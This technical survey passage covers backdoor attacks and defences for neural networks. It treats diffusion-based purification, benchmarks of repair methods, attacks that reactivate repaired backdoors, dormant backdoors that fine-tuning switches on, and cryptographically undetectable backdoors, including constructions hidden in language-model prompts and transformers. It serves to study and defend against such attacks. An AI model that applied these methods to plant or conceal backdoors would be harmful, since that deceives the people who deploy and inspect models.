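The reverse process receives only the noisy image, so it can't make clean and triggered inputs easier to tell apart than they were after the noise was added. If the total variation distance between their noisy versions is 0.20, the probability of any particular answer after denoising differs by at most 0.20 between the clean and triggered inputs. The guarantee against triggers therefore comes entirely from the noise, and the diffusion model serves to recover accuracy.

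For patches, the amount of noise required is again far too large. Diffusion models usually scale colour values from −1 to 1, which doubles the length of the white 3 × 3 patch to 10.4. A ratio of 0.5 then requires σ_t ≈ 20.8, at which the image keeps only about 5% of its original strength. The diffusion model would generate a new image, and the network would classify that instead of the original.

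In practice, a purifier uses far less noise than that. It relies on the slightly damaged trigger failing to activate the backdoor, or on the diffusion model replacing the trigger with something more natural. Neither is guaranteed, so the purifier's effectiveness has to be tested.

*Mask and Restore* (2023) tested DiffPure on backdoored networks and found that it purified only some of the triggered images and left a high ASR. Clean accuracy also fell because the reverse process altered the images' content. The paper gives the example of face recognition, which depends on fine details that a diffusion model may redraw. Diffusion was so slow that the comparison used only 500 test images.

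*DiffSmooth* (2023) combines diffusion with smoothing and proves that, with high probability, the restored image lies close to the original clean one. This result, too, was about adversarial examples. Closeness is reassuring for an honest model, which mostly answers correctly near clean inputs, but it isn't enough for a backdoored one. If the attacker has corrupted the model's answers near x*, a purifier that returns an image close to x* returns one that the model gets wrong. And if the attacker wants a wrong answer for x* itself, the input has no trigger for the purifier to remove.

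### Blurring, cutting out and local noise

Because a level of noise that removes patches also destroys the image, other purifiers damage the input in different ways.

*Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduces zero-shot image purification (ZIP). ZIP applies a linear transformation such as blurring to the image, then restores the detail with a pre-trained diffusion model. "Zero-shot" means that the defender needs no clean or poisoned examples and no information about the suspect model's internals.

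If A is the transformation and v is the trigger, then the damaged version of a triggered image is

A(x + v) = Ax + Av.

When Av = 0, the clean and triggered images are identical after blurring, so a diffusion model that sees only the blurred image can't restore the trigger. Suppose A replaces each 2 × 2 block of pixels with its average. A chessboard pattern that alternates between +5 and −5 averages to zero in every block, so it disappears. A solid patch that fills several blocks is unchanged. Chessboard patterns were the hardest for activation clipping, so the two repairs have different weaknesses. An attacker who knows A only has to choose a trigger for which Av is large.

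Februus, an earlier method, removes patch triggers by cutting out the region of the image that most influences the network's decision and filling the gap with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model trained to produce realistic images. If the removed region covers the whole patch, none of the patch's pixels can reach the classifier. Februus therefore depends on finding the right region, and it helps little if the trigger covers the whole image. Finding the region also requires access to the network's internals, so Februus isn't a black-box method, as *Mask and Restore* notes. Februus did purify backdoored images in that paper's tests. The paper's own method looks for triggers with a masked autoencoder, a model that learns to fill in hidden parts of an image.

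Other methods vary the amount of noise across the image. *Salient Conditional Diffusion for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) first adds noise to the salient regions and restores them with a diffusion model. It then treats the rest of the image with less noise, in case the trigger extends across the whole image.

Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *SampDetox*, based their version on a study of ten attacks on CIFAR-10, with 200 images for each. They measured a trigger's visibility using a standard index of structural similarity between the clean and triggered images, rescaled so that 0 means identical and 1 means as different as possible. They measured a triggered image's robustness by mixing it with random noise,

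(1 − η) · (triggered image) + η · (noise),

and recording the share η at which the model stopped giving the attacker's label. Triggers with a visibility below 0.13 all failed before η reached 0.18. The images that withstood more noise than that all had highly visible triggers.

SampDetox adds noise and removes it in two stages. The first stage adds light noise to the whole image and removes it with a diffusion model, which should destroy faint triggers. SampDetox then compares the denoised image with the original input. Ordinary regions should come back almost unchanged, but the diffusion model should fail to reproduce a conspicuous trigger, so a large difference marks its position. The second stage adds noise to each pixel in proportion to this difference and denoises again.

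Yang and colleagues support the use of noise with a theorem. If P_t and Q_t are the distributions of the clean and triggered image after t noise steps, then

KL(P_{t+1} ‖ Q_{t+1}) ≤ KL(P_t ‖ Q_t),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. More noise therefore never makes the trigger easier to find. The theorem doesn't determine how much noise is enough. For a single pair of images, the divergence works out as r²/(2σ_t²). The 3 × 3 patch still has a divergence of 54 when σ_t = 1, whereas a total variation of 0.20 corresponds to a divergence of 0.125. For visible triggers, then, SampDetox depends on its second stage, which compares the restored image with the original and so falls outside the argument that denoising can only preserve or reduce the difference.

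### Tests against patches and patterns

Yang and colleagues report that SampDetox defends effectively against a range of attacks. *Lite-BD* (2026), from a rival team, reports less favourable results. It compares ZIP and SampDetox on CIFAR-10 with its own purifier, which combines several image transformations and needs less computation. "Correct" in the table below is the share of triggered images that received their true label.

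| Attack | ASR, no repair | ASR, ZIP | Correct, ZIP | ASR, SampDetox | Correct, SampDetox | ASR, Lite-BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 100% | 100% | 2.2% | 98.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Blended (faint pattern) | 99.9% | 6.4% | 72.4% | 6.3% | 64.8% | 2.3% |
| WaNet (warping) | 100% | 5.4% | 82.7% | 5.4% | 73.7% | 5.2% |
| SIG (stripes, correct labels) | 99.9% | 92.0% | 7.9% | 30.7% | 30.9% | 35.6% |
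| CL (correct labels) | 100% | 100% | 2.2% | 93.8% | 8.4% | 0.0% |

ZIP and SampDetox nearly eliminated the faint pattern and the warping, but they hardly affected the BadNets patch. For ZIP this fits the linear argument, since blurring preserves a solid patch. Stripes wider than the blur would also survive, which may be why SIG did so well against ZIP. The result for SampDetox is harder to explain, because its second stage is designed to find visible patches. The settings may have been wrong for this trigger, or the diffusion model may have reproduced the patch so well that the comparison missed it. As with the disagreement over adversarial neuron pruning, the figures come from a competitor, and the original method may do better when its designers run it.

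SampDetox also reduced clean accuracy more than ZIP did, to 76% to 79% compared with 87% to 89%. Clean accuracy without any repair was 87% to 95%. Of Lite-BD's two versions, the one in the table did worst on SIG, and the other lowered SIG's ASR to 1.1% but left Blended's at 16.4%.

As with other repairs, a low ASR doesn't mean the predictions are right. ShrinkPad, a much simpler method in the same comparison, shrinks the image and pads the edges. It reduced the ASR for SIG to 0.1%, but only 36% of the triggered images got their true label, and clean accuracy was 74%.

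ZIP has similar trouble with patches outside CIFAR-10. *BadToken* (2025) planted backdoors in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, so that a trigger changes particular words in its captions. In one example, the model captioned a picture of two dogs, one in a Santa hat, as two cats. ZIP weakened the attack but didn't remove it. The purified images still contained most of the features that activate the backdoor, especially when the trigger was a patch.

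*BDFirewall* (2025) attributes ZIP's failures to treating every trigger the same way, and instead handles triggers in three stages, from highly visible to faint. *SemPurify* (2026) proposes purification that accounts for the image's meaning. Both methods aim to clean more selectively, and they rely on the assumption that a trigger looks different from the content around it.

### Natural-looking triggers and attackers who expect purification

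A purifier cannot directly identify what is malicious. A diffusion model learns what ordinary images look like and tends to remove whatever looks out of place. Yang and colleagues therefore assume that their diffusion model's training data contain no information about the trigger.

Natural triggers break this assumption. The face-recognition backdoor that Liu and colleagues repaired with fine-pruning responded to a particular pair of sunglasses. Any large collection of face photographs includes people in sunglasses, so a diffusion model trained on it would probably restore the sunglasses after light noise. SampDetox would then find little difference between the original and restored images in that area and would add little noise there in its second stage. With enough noise, the purifier might replace the sunglasses with invented eyes, but it would do the same to every honest user who wears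 sunglasses. Face recognition is also the task where *Mask and Restore* found that redrawing details lowers clean accuracy.

Large triggers cause a related problem. Removing a small patch does little harm because the rest of the image still shows what the object is. But if the trigger covers half the image, or overlaps the object the network has to recognise, removing it also removes the evidence for the correct label. A generative model can fill the gap with plausible content, but that content may belong to the wrong class.

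The study behind SampDetox found no triggers that were both faint and robust to noise among ten published attacks, but none of those attacks was designed to survive SampDetox. Yang and colleagues allow the attacker full control of training, so an attacker could adapt by running poisoned images through the purifier before training on them. The network would then learn to respond to whatever remains of the trigger after purification. If anything consistent remains, the purifier no longer protects against it. Only enough noise to make clean and triggered images overlap would rule this out, and for most triggers that much noise destroys the image.

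Research on related defences suggests that attackers would make the effort. Image compression also discards fine detail and can disable a trigger by accident, and *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) examines this failure and how attacks can adapt to it. For adversarial examples, the paper that introduced DiffPure also gives a way to compute gradients through the entire purification process, because a strong adaptive attack needs them, and *DiffAttack* (2023) presents attacks designed for diffusion-based purifiers. Those attackers have to fool a classifier that hasn't been tampered with, using only a small change to each input. Someone who plants a backdoor has an easier task, since they can also train the classifier to help the attack succeed.

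## Whether repaired models stay repaired

Published results for backdoor repairs are hard to compare because each team chooses its own attacks, networks, settings and amount of clean data. Most teams also measure the attack success rate only once, with the original trigger, right after the repair. Later researchers have tested many repairs under the same conditions, or tried to restore backdoors that seemed to have been removed.

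### Sixteen repairs under the same conditions

*BackdoorBench* (2024) provides shared code for attacks and defences so that researchers can compare them under the same conditions. Its evaluation covers 11,492 pairings of attack and defence, using four datasets, four models and five poisoning rates.

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) adapted this code to compare 16 repairs in 122,236 experiments. Its 288 attack scenarios combine eight attacks, three datasets (CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet), four architectures and three poisoning rates (1%, 5% and 10%). The team ran each test ten times with different clean images, giving the defender 2, 10 or 100 per class. On CIFAR-10 that is 20, 100 or 1,000 images in total, whereas the papers that introduced FT-SAM and BI-BAU used 2,500 in their main tests.

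Besides the ASR, the study measures how much clean accuracy the repair costs and how far triggered images remain from getting their correct labels:

accuracy loss = (A − A′)/A and recovery gap = (A − R′)/A.

A and A′ are clean accuracy before and after the repair, and R′ is the share of triggered images that the repaired network labels correctly. If a network's clean accuracy falls from 90% to 85.5%, the accuracy loss is 5%. If it also labels 63% of triggered images correctly after the repair, the recovery gap is 30%, even if the ASR is zero.

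The baseline was fine-pruning for the pruning methods and plain fine-tuning for the methods that retrain the network. Dunnett and colleagues count activation clipping as a form of pruning. Liu and colleagues had tested both baselines in 2018. The table also includes two fine-tuning methods, neural attention distillation (NAD) and feature shift tuning (FST). NAD fine-tunes a copy of the network, then trains the original to match the copy's internal attention to each image. FST resets the final layer and trains it to differ from the old one.

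| Repair | Baseline | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | Fine-pruning | Similar medians, more variable ASR |
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | Fine-pruning | Similar medians, more variable accuracy loss |
| Activation clipping (MM-BD) | Fine-pruning | Worse, with a high median ASR |
| Neural Cleanse (CIFAR-10 only) | Fine-pruning | Clearly worse ASR and recovery |
| FT-SAM | Fine-tuning | Lower and steadier ASR, more accuracy lost |
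| SAU | Fine-tuning | Lower and steadier ASR, more accuracy lost |
| NAD | Fine-tuning | Similar, more variable accuracy loss |
| FST | Fine-tuning | Slightly lower ASR, worse recovery |
| I-BAU | Fine-tuning | Worse on all three measures |

None of the eight newer pruning methods beat fine-pruning overall. Of the six newer fine-tuning methods, only FT-SAM and SAU beat plain fine-tuning, and both lost some clean accuracy.

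Fine-pruning and several other methods usually work and have a low median ASR. But their results have a long tail, and in some cases the backdoor still succeeds often. Without the trigger, a defender can't tell which has happened. FT-SAM and SAU are safer choices because their results varied less.

The hardest attacks to remove were Blended and ISSBA, which uses a faint pattern that differs from image to image. FT-SAM performed poorly against both, and SAU performed poorly against ISSBA and WaNet. Most repairs also had widely varying results against BadNets, which is surprising for such an early and widely tested attack.

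Having fewer clean images mainly hurt the fine-tuning methods, which lost more accuracy. Harder datasets raised the ASR after ANP, FT-SAM and SAU. ANP left a higher ASR on MobileNet, and channel Lipschitz pruning lost much more accuracy on EfficientNet, but SAU's results hardly changed across architectures. The poisoning rate made little difference to most repairs but affected the ASR after FT-SAM.

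Dunnett and colleagues attribute much of this variation to how researchers design repairs. A team notices a pattern in a few backdoored networks, such as the link between triggers and channels with high Lipschitz bounds, and builds a repair method on it. The benchmark results suggest that none of these patterns holds for backdoors in general.

The study used default or published settings throughout, which disadvantages methods that need tuning. I-BAU, for example, did much better in its designers' tests. But a real defender can tune only for clean accuracy, so default settings are a reasonable test of the results that defender would get. The ranking is weaker evidence about adaptive attackers, because the newest of the eight attacks dates from 2022, before FT-SAM and SAU existed.

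### What a low attack success rate shows

The ASR depends on both the network's weights w and the trigger v, and a test after a repair measures it for one w and one v. On CIFAR-10, the test typically uses the 9,000 images outside the target class. If the network gives none of them the attacker's label, the true rate for similar images is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. A low ASR is therefore strong evidence that this trigger no longer works on this network, and a high ASR proves that the repair failed.

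In tests by Dunnett and colleagues, recovery of the correct labels varied widely, even after repair with FT-SAM and SAU, and was often worse than the attack success rate and accuracy loss would suggest. SAU was the only method they surveyed whose designers had measured recovery.

A low ASR also does not rule out that a slightly different trigger would work on the same weights, or that the original trigger would work again if the weights changed. The second possibility matters because owners often fine-tune a network on new data after repairing it.

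### Altering the trigger

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* introduces a measure of how much of a backdoor remains inside a repaired network. The backdoor existence coefficient compares how three networks respond to triggered images: the backdoored network, the repaired one and one that never had a backdoor. In each layer, the researchers select the neurons that the trigger affects most in the backdoored network. They then calculate how closely the other two networks' responses resemble the backdoored network's, on a scale where identical responses score 1. With S_r for the repaired network and S_c for the clean one, the layer's score is

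(S_r − S_c)/(1 − S_c),

and the coefficient is the average over all layers. If S_c is 0.4 and S_r is 0.85, for example, the score is 0.75. A coefficient of 0 means that the repaired network resembles the backdoored one no more than a clean network does.

The coefficient remained well above zero after repairs that cut the ASR to almost nothing. It was relatively low for SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU, and high for FST. Because FST resets the final layer, the researchers suggest that it mainly cuts the connection between the backdoor's features and the output. However, repair starts from the backdoored network's weights, so the repaired network might still resemble the backdoored one even if the backdoor were gone.

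The researchers therefore also tested whether they could reactivate the backdoor. They searched for a single small change to the trigger, at most 5% of the range of each colour value, that would work on many images. The white-box search used the repaired network's weights, and the black-box search used up to 10,000 queries per image. The table shows averages over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, where each repair had 5% of the clean training data. The last row shows the results of the same search on networks that never had a backdoor.

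| Repair | ASR, original trigger | ASR, altered trigger (white-box) | ASR, altered trigger (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% |
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% |
| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.3% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |
| Never backdoored | – | 85.0% | 57.0% |

The search fooled clean networks (last row) almost as often as repaired ones (first six rows), so the table is only weak evidence that the backdoor survived every repair. In the black-box test, the networks repaired with NAD, SAU and FST were harder to fool than a clean network. SAU may have had this effect because it is a form of adversarial training, which makes a network more resistant to small changes of any kind.

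The gap is wider on Tiny ImageNet, where the white-box search succeeded 71.0% of the time on repaired networks and 39.8% on clean ones. Across four combinations of network and dataset, it succeeded on average 79.3% of the time on repaired networks and 61.7% on clean ones. Repaired networks seem more vulnerable, but much of the altered trigger's success comes from a weakness that clean networks share.

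An attacker with little or no access to the repaired network can repair copies of the backdoored network, find a change that works on those copies, and hope it also works on the repaired network. This gave average attack success rates between 70.3% and 99.5% against five of the six repair methods. The figures for the sixth, FT-SAM, are identical to I-BAU's white-box results, which looks like a copying error.

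The researchers also tried to counter the black-box search by adding random noise to each query. At the highest noise level, clean accuracy fell to 67–70%, but the attack still succeeded 57–75% of the time.

The same approach worked on CLIP. After repair with CleanCLIP, four backdoors had an average attack success rate of 26.8% with their original triggers and 80.5% with triggers altered in the white-box test.

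### Retraining with a few poisoned images

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, used a test that separates repaired networks from clean ones much more clearly. They trained each repaired CIFAR-10 network for five more epochs on about 1,000 images, one to ten of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. Planting the backdoor had taken 2,500 such images. They used so few because more could teach the backdoor to a clean network, and the test would then no longer measure what the repair had left behind.

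They tested ANP, I-BAU, FT-SAM, FST and BTI-DBF. BTI-DBF reconstructs triggers and trains the network to ignore them. For comparison, they included a clean network and exact purification, an ideal repair in which the defender knows the real trigger and fine-tunes on triggered images with correct labels. The table also includes their own method, path-aware minimisation (PAM). The averages cover four attacks on ResNet-18 (BadNets, Blended, ISSBA and a clean-label attack).

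| Network | Average ASR before retraining | Average ASR after retraining | Range after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% | 54.9–100% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% | 94.0–100% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% | 72.2–100% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% | 85.5–100% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% | 68.6–100% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% | 0.4–4.9% |
| PAM | 2.2% | 4.6% | 2.7–8.3% |
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2–8.1% |

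The clean network barely learned the backdoor from so few examples, so the five existing repairs must have left something that made relearning easy. Exact purification shows that a repair can avoid this if the defender knows the trigger. In their 2026 paper on adversarial unlearning, Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with ANP, BTI-DBF and SAU, and the ASR rose above 80% in most cases. SAU was one of the two best methods in the benchmark by Dunnett and colleagues, so a good ranking there doesn't mean that a repair will last.

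To use this weakness directly, an attacker has to influence later training, which could happen if the owner keeps collecting data from the source that supplied the original poison. Min and colleagues also developed an attack that doesn't change the repaired network's weights. It learns small changes to triggered images that make the repaired network respond as the retrained one would. On CIFAR-10, the attack raised the average ASR by 66 points and had little effect on clean images or clean networks.

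The first version of this attack also worked on clean networks, so Min and colleagues added a penalty for changes that work on an exactly purified network. The low ASR on clean networks is partly a result of this penalty. The attack also needs a retrained copy of the repaired network to imitate, which an outsider may not be able to make. Changes prepared against one repair method had an average ASR of 32.1% on networks repaired by other methods.

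### Moving further away from the backdoored network

To explain why the repairs are so easy to undo, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored network, w₀, with those of a repaired one, w₁:

(1 − t)w₀ + t w₁, with t between 0 and 1.

With exact purification, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed low until the backdoored network made up more than 80% of the mixture. With the other repairs, the ASR tended to pass 20% soon after that share exceeded half. Min and colleagues conclude that the other repairs stop too early, at weights where the trigger no longer works but brief training can make it work again.

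PAM tries to move the weights further away. It solves

min over w of L(w + ρ(w₀ − w)/‖w₀ − w‖),

where L is the loss on clean images and on reconstructed triggered images with correct labels. At each step, the method moves a distance ρ back towards the backdoored network, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the current weights. The backdoor is stronger at that point, so the gradient still pushes against it after the current network has stopped responding to the trigger. FT-SAM also uses gradients at disturbed weights, but its disturbance need not point towards the backdoored network.

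On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, PAM lowered average clean accuracy from 94.6% to 92.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell from 73.1% to 68.2%, and the average ASR after retraining was 7.5%, with 14.3% for ISSBA. The 7.5% comes from the paper's table and is inconsistent with its text, which gives an average below 4.5% for all three datasets tested. PAM still resisted retraining far better than the five existing repairs.

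PAM has some of the usual weaknesses of heuristics. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues set ρ to 0.5 for two attacks and 0.9 for the others, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't choose ρ this way. They suggest choosing ρ by watching clean accuracy, and report that results change little once ρ exceeds 0.3. They tested only data-poisoning attacks, so their results don't cover an attacker who controls training and prepares for PAM.

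PAM also depends on BTI-DBF to reconstruct the triggered images. Zhu and colleagues argue that this makes PAM less effective against backdoors whose features overlap with those of the clean task, because BTI-DBF reconstructs their triggers poorly. Their method, BI-BAU, generates its training images without BTI-DBF, and they report that ASR stays low after reactivation attacks.

### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

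The attacks so far revive a backdoor that a defender has tried to remove. An attacker can also deliver a network whose backdoor is already dormant and wait for the owner to activate it. Shin and Park (2024), in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, call their version DeferBad. The attacker plants a backdoor, then retrains part of the network to ignore the trigger, in a deliberately fragile way that ordinary fine-tuning on clean data tends to undo. Unlike the attacks based on machine unlearning, which need someone to request a deletion, DeferBad requires no further action from the attacker.

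Language models can lose some of their safety training when someone fine-tunes them on ordinary data. Shin and Park drew on this observation and tested the idea on image classifiers. In the CIFAR-10 tests below, the owner fine-tunes the network with clean images that the attacker hadn't used.

| Architecture | Attack | ASR when planted | ASR when hidden | ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
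| ResNet-18 | BadNets | 97.1% | 0.1% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-18 | ISSBA | 100% | 0.3% | 84.7% |
| VGG-16 | BadNets | 96.7% | 0.0% | 93.2% |
| VGG-16 | ISSBA | 99.7% | 0.6% | 48.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | BadNets | 97.4% | 0.5% | 86.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ISSBA | 99.8% | 0.4% | 58.2% |

The paper's text gives higher figures for EfficientNet, 97.35% and 61.68%. The first is the table's value from before the attacker hid the backdoor, and the second matches the result of a test on JPEG-compressed images. Clean accuracy changed by no more than 1.5 points during fine-tuning, so the owner would have no reason to suspect anything.

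How much of the backdoor returns depends on how the owner fine-tunes the model. The ASR tended to be higher when the owner fine-tuned fewer layers. Fine-tuning more layers sometimes left the ASR below 10% for EfficientNet, and for VGG-16 with ISSBA. Fine-tuning on images of a different quality didn't prevent activation. With JPEG-compressed images, the ISSBA backdoor in VGG-16 reached an ASR of about 98% or more, roughly double the figure in the table.

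Before fine-tuning, even a tester who knew the trigger would measure an attack success rate below 1% for the dormant backdoor. Detection methods also find little evidence of it. On Neural Cleanse's scale, where a high score suggests a backdoor, the network with the dormant backdoor scored 0.67, compared with 0.78 for a clean network and 4.02 for an ordinary BadNets network.

Shin and Park also applied fine-pruning to the dormant ResNet-18 network with the BadNets trigger. On CIFAR-10, the ASR after pruning and fine-tuning was about 40% no matter how many neurons they pruned, so the network was more dangerous after the procedure than before. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR fell to nearly zero as they pruned more neurons.

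The CIFAR-10 result suggests that any repair involving fine-tuning may itself activate a dormant backdoor. FT-SAM and adversarial unlearning change the weights differently from plain fine-tuning and might remove the backdoor instead, but Shin and Park didn't include them among the seven defences they tested. They call for checks throughout a model's working life. Inspecting the network again after each round of fine-tuning would at least give detectors a chance to find a backdoor that the fine-tuning had activated.

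## Cryptographic backdoors and what they imply for each repair

With a cryptographic backdoor, such as the undetectable backdoors in the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues, only the attacker can produce the triggered inputs needed to measure the attack success rate (ASR). The paper's proofs only partly settle whether pruning, clipping or further training removes these backdoors, which is a separate question from whether anyone can detect them.

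### Backdoors built on digital signatures

A digital signature proves that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The signer generates a secret signing key and a public verification key together. The signing key produces a signature, which is a string of bits, for any message, and anyone can check it with the verification key. Without the signing key, producing a valid signature is computationally infeasible, even for someone who has seen valid signatures on many other messages of their choice. Cryptographers can build signature schemes from any one-way function, a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

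Suppose a bank's loan classifier reads each application as a string of bits. The attacker treats most of the application as the message and uses its least important digits to hold a signature. The backdoored model checks whether these digits are a valid signature of the rest. If they are, it gives the answer that the attacker has encoded in one further bit. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer. With h for the original model, w for the message, y for the answer bit and σ for the signature, the backdoored model returns

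the answer encoded by y, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

If the signature is n bits long, the trigger changes at most n + 1 bits of the input.

A fixed password in the same digits would also work as a trigger, but anyone who read the model's code could find it, and anyone who saw one triggered application could copy it into another. A signature avoids both problems because the model contains only the verification key, which doesn't help anyone sign, and a signature for one application is not valid for another.

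The two models therefore differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Finding such an input without the signing key would require forging a signature, so no efficient algorithm can do it, even if it can read all of the backdoored model's code.

Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability by comparing the backdoored model with the output of an honest training procedure. Let A be any efficient algorithm that examines a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if, for every A that can only query the model,

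|Pr[A outputs 1 on an honest model] − Pr[A outputs 1 on a backdoored model]|

is negligible. This means that the difference shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the security parameter n, such as the length of the signature, grows. White-box undetectability requires the same when A receives the complete description of the model, including every weight. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, this is a strictly stronger guarantee, because a white-box tester can also run every check available to a black-box tester.

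Goldwasser and colleagues proved only black-box undetectability for the signature backdoor, and did not try to hide the part of the model that verifies signatures. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes this part as easy to discover by inspecting the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that a network only four layers deep can verify certain signatures, so the verifier might blend into a larger network, but they did not prove that it would go unnoticed. An inspector who finds the verifier knows that there is a backdoor but still can't produce a trigger.

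The signature backdoor is also non-replicable. This means that someone who can ask the attacker for triggered versions of as many inputs as they like has essentially no advantage in making a new triggered input over someone who has only the model. The definition is comparative because most models have ordinary adversarial examples, which anyone might find without knowing about the backdoor.

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports a working version for image classification, in which the verifier runs alongside the original network. Verifying signatures considerably increased the computation needed to run the model, and the attack required that users have only black-box access.

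### Tampering only with the random numbers

The 2022 paper's white-box result covers a simpler type of model. A random Fourier feature network has one hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random and then leaves alone. Training fits only the output weights. For an input x, the network's answer is the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)),

where gᵢ is a list of random weights drawn from a normal distribution, bᵢ is a random offset and wᵢ is a trained output weight.

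To plant the backdoor, the attacker picks a secret list of numbers v, the key, and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · v is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or −2.5. Adding v to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of π, which reverses its sign:

cos(2π(gᵢ · (x + v) + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

All the terms change sign, so the sum does too, and the network gives the opposite answer, as long as the original sum is not too close to zero.

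The attacker uses the agreed data and training algorithm. A customer could therefore demand cryptographic proof that the supplier ran that algorithm on that data and still receive a backdoored network, unless the proof also covered the random numbers used in training.

To detect this backdoor, a tester would have to distinguish the attacker's gᵢ from ordinary normally distributed ones. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an efficient test would give an efficient quantum algorithm for two problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The first is to estimate the length of the shortest vector between two grid points, and the second is to find a full set of short vectors that point in independent directions. The proof assumes that at least one of these problems is hard for quantum computers. Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on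 similar assumptions.

For an input of d numbers, the key changes about d^(1/c) of them and has a length of 2d^(1/(2c)), where c is a constant the attacker chooses. With d = 10,000 and c = 2, it changes 100 numbers and has a length of 20. The lattice problem here has about 100 dimensions, far fewer than lattice-based encryption normally uses. Changing fewer numbers therefore makes the backdoor less secure.

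This backdoor is replicable because the same key works on every input, and anyone who has an input and its triggered version can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

A second construction uses a network with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. The attacker makes the random weights vary more along one secret direction, and the trigger moves the input in that direction. Detecting the backdoor would refute a standard conjecture about the hardness of finding a planted clique, which is a group of points in a random graph that are all connected. Eggen and colleagues note that the guarantee is slightly weaker here, because a tester's advantage tends to zero but may not be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

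Both white-box proofs need hidden weights drawn from a known random distribution, because that distribution defines an honest model. Nobody can write down such a distribution for the weights of an ordinary trained network, which is one reason *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* calls the 2022 construction theoretical.

### Extensions to deeper networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks trained in any way, provided the supplier obfuscates them before delivery. Obfuscation makes a program's code very hard to understand without changing what the program does. Companies might use it to protect trade secrets. The paper uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of equal size give the same output on every input, no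 efficient tester can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

An honest supplier trains a network, converts it into a logic circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. A dishonest supplier adds a backdoor to the circuit before obfuscating it. The two circuits differ on triggered inputs, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them directly.

Kalavasis and colleagues get around this with a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short secret seed into a longer string that looks random to any efficient tester. The backdoor opens only if part of the input is a seed that generates a particular string stored in the circuit. If the attacker had stored a truly random string, almost certainly no seed would generate it. The backdoor could then never open, so the circuit would behave exactly like the honest one, and obfuscation would hide the difference. Because no efficient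 tester can tell a generated string from a random one, the circuit with a working seed is just as hard to detect. A signature check also makes the backdoor non-replicable.

The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, and it compares the backdoored network only with honest networks that are also obfuscated. A customer who expected an ordinary network would presumably notice an obfuscated one. Known obfuscation methods are far too slow for practical use.

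For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues hide the seed in the prompt, for example as a pattern of typing errors. They assume that a suitable way to hide messages in text exists, and they leave non-replicability for future work. They did not test the attacks against repairs. They acknowledge that adding noise to a classifier's input, or having another model correct the typing errors, could stop these attacks, but they expect that attackers could adapt.

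Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions into transformers, the type of network behind most language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient algorithm can elicit the backdoor's hidden behaviour, even with full access to the weights, but the construction is not fully white-box undetectable. As with the signature backdoor, an inspector might therefore detect the backdoor without being able to trigger it.

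Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that a backdoor can be undetectable even to testers with unlimited computing power. Their networks start with a fixed random matrix that compresses an input of n whole numbers into m numbers. The attacker picks a secret list z of 1s and −1s and draws the matrix so that it maps z to nearly zero. The inputs x and x + z are far apart, but the rest of the network receives nearly the same values for both. The attacker can therefore make the network treat one input as the other, but can't choose any label they like.

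A tester's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, that is roughly 0.1. A tester with unlimited computation could find z by exhaustive search, but this would be little evidence of a backdoor, because honest random matrices also shrink some lists almost to zero. However, nobody knows such a list for an honest matrix, and finding one efficiently would break standard lattice assumptions. The proof also requires that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, a condition ordinary networks may not meet.

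Eggen and colleagues give up a proof of undetectability to attack networks that people use in practice. They plant backdoors in a ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer, an image classifier built on the transformer design. Every network that can tell two classes apart must have some internal direction that separates them. The attack strengthens the network's response along that direction and computes a trigger that pushes images of one class across the boundary into the other class. It changes only the output layer's weights. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that no practical test can detect the change.

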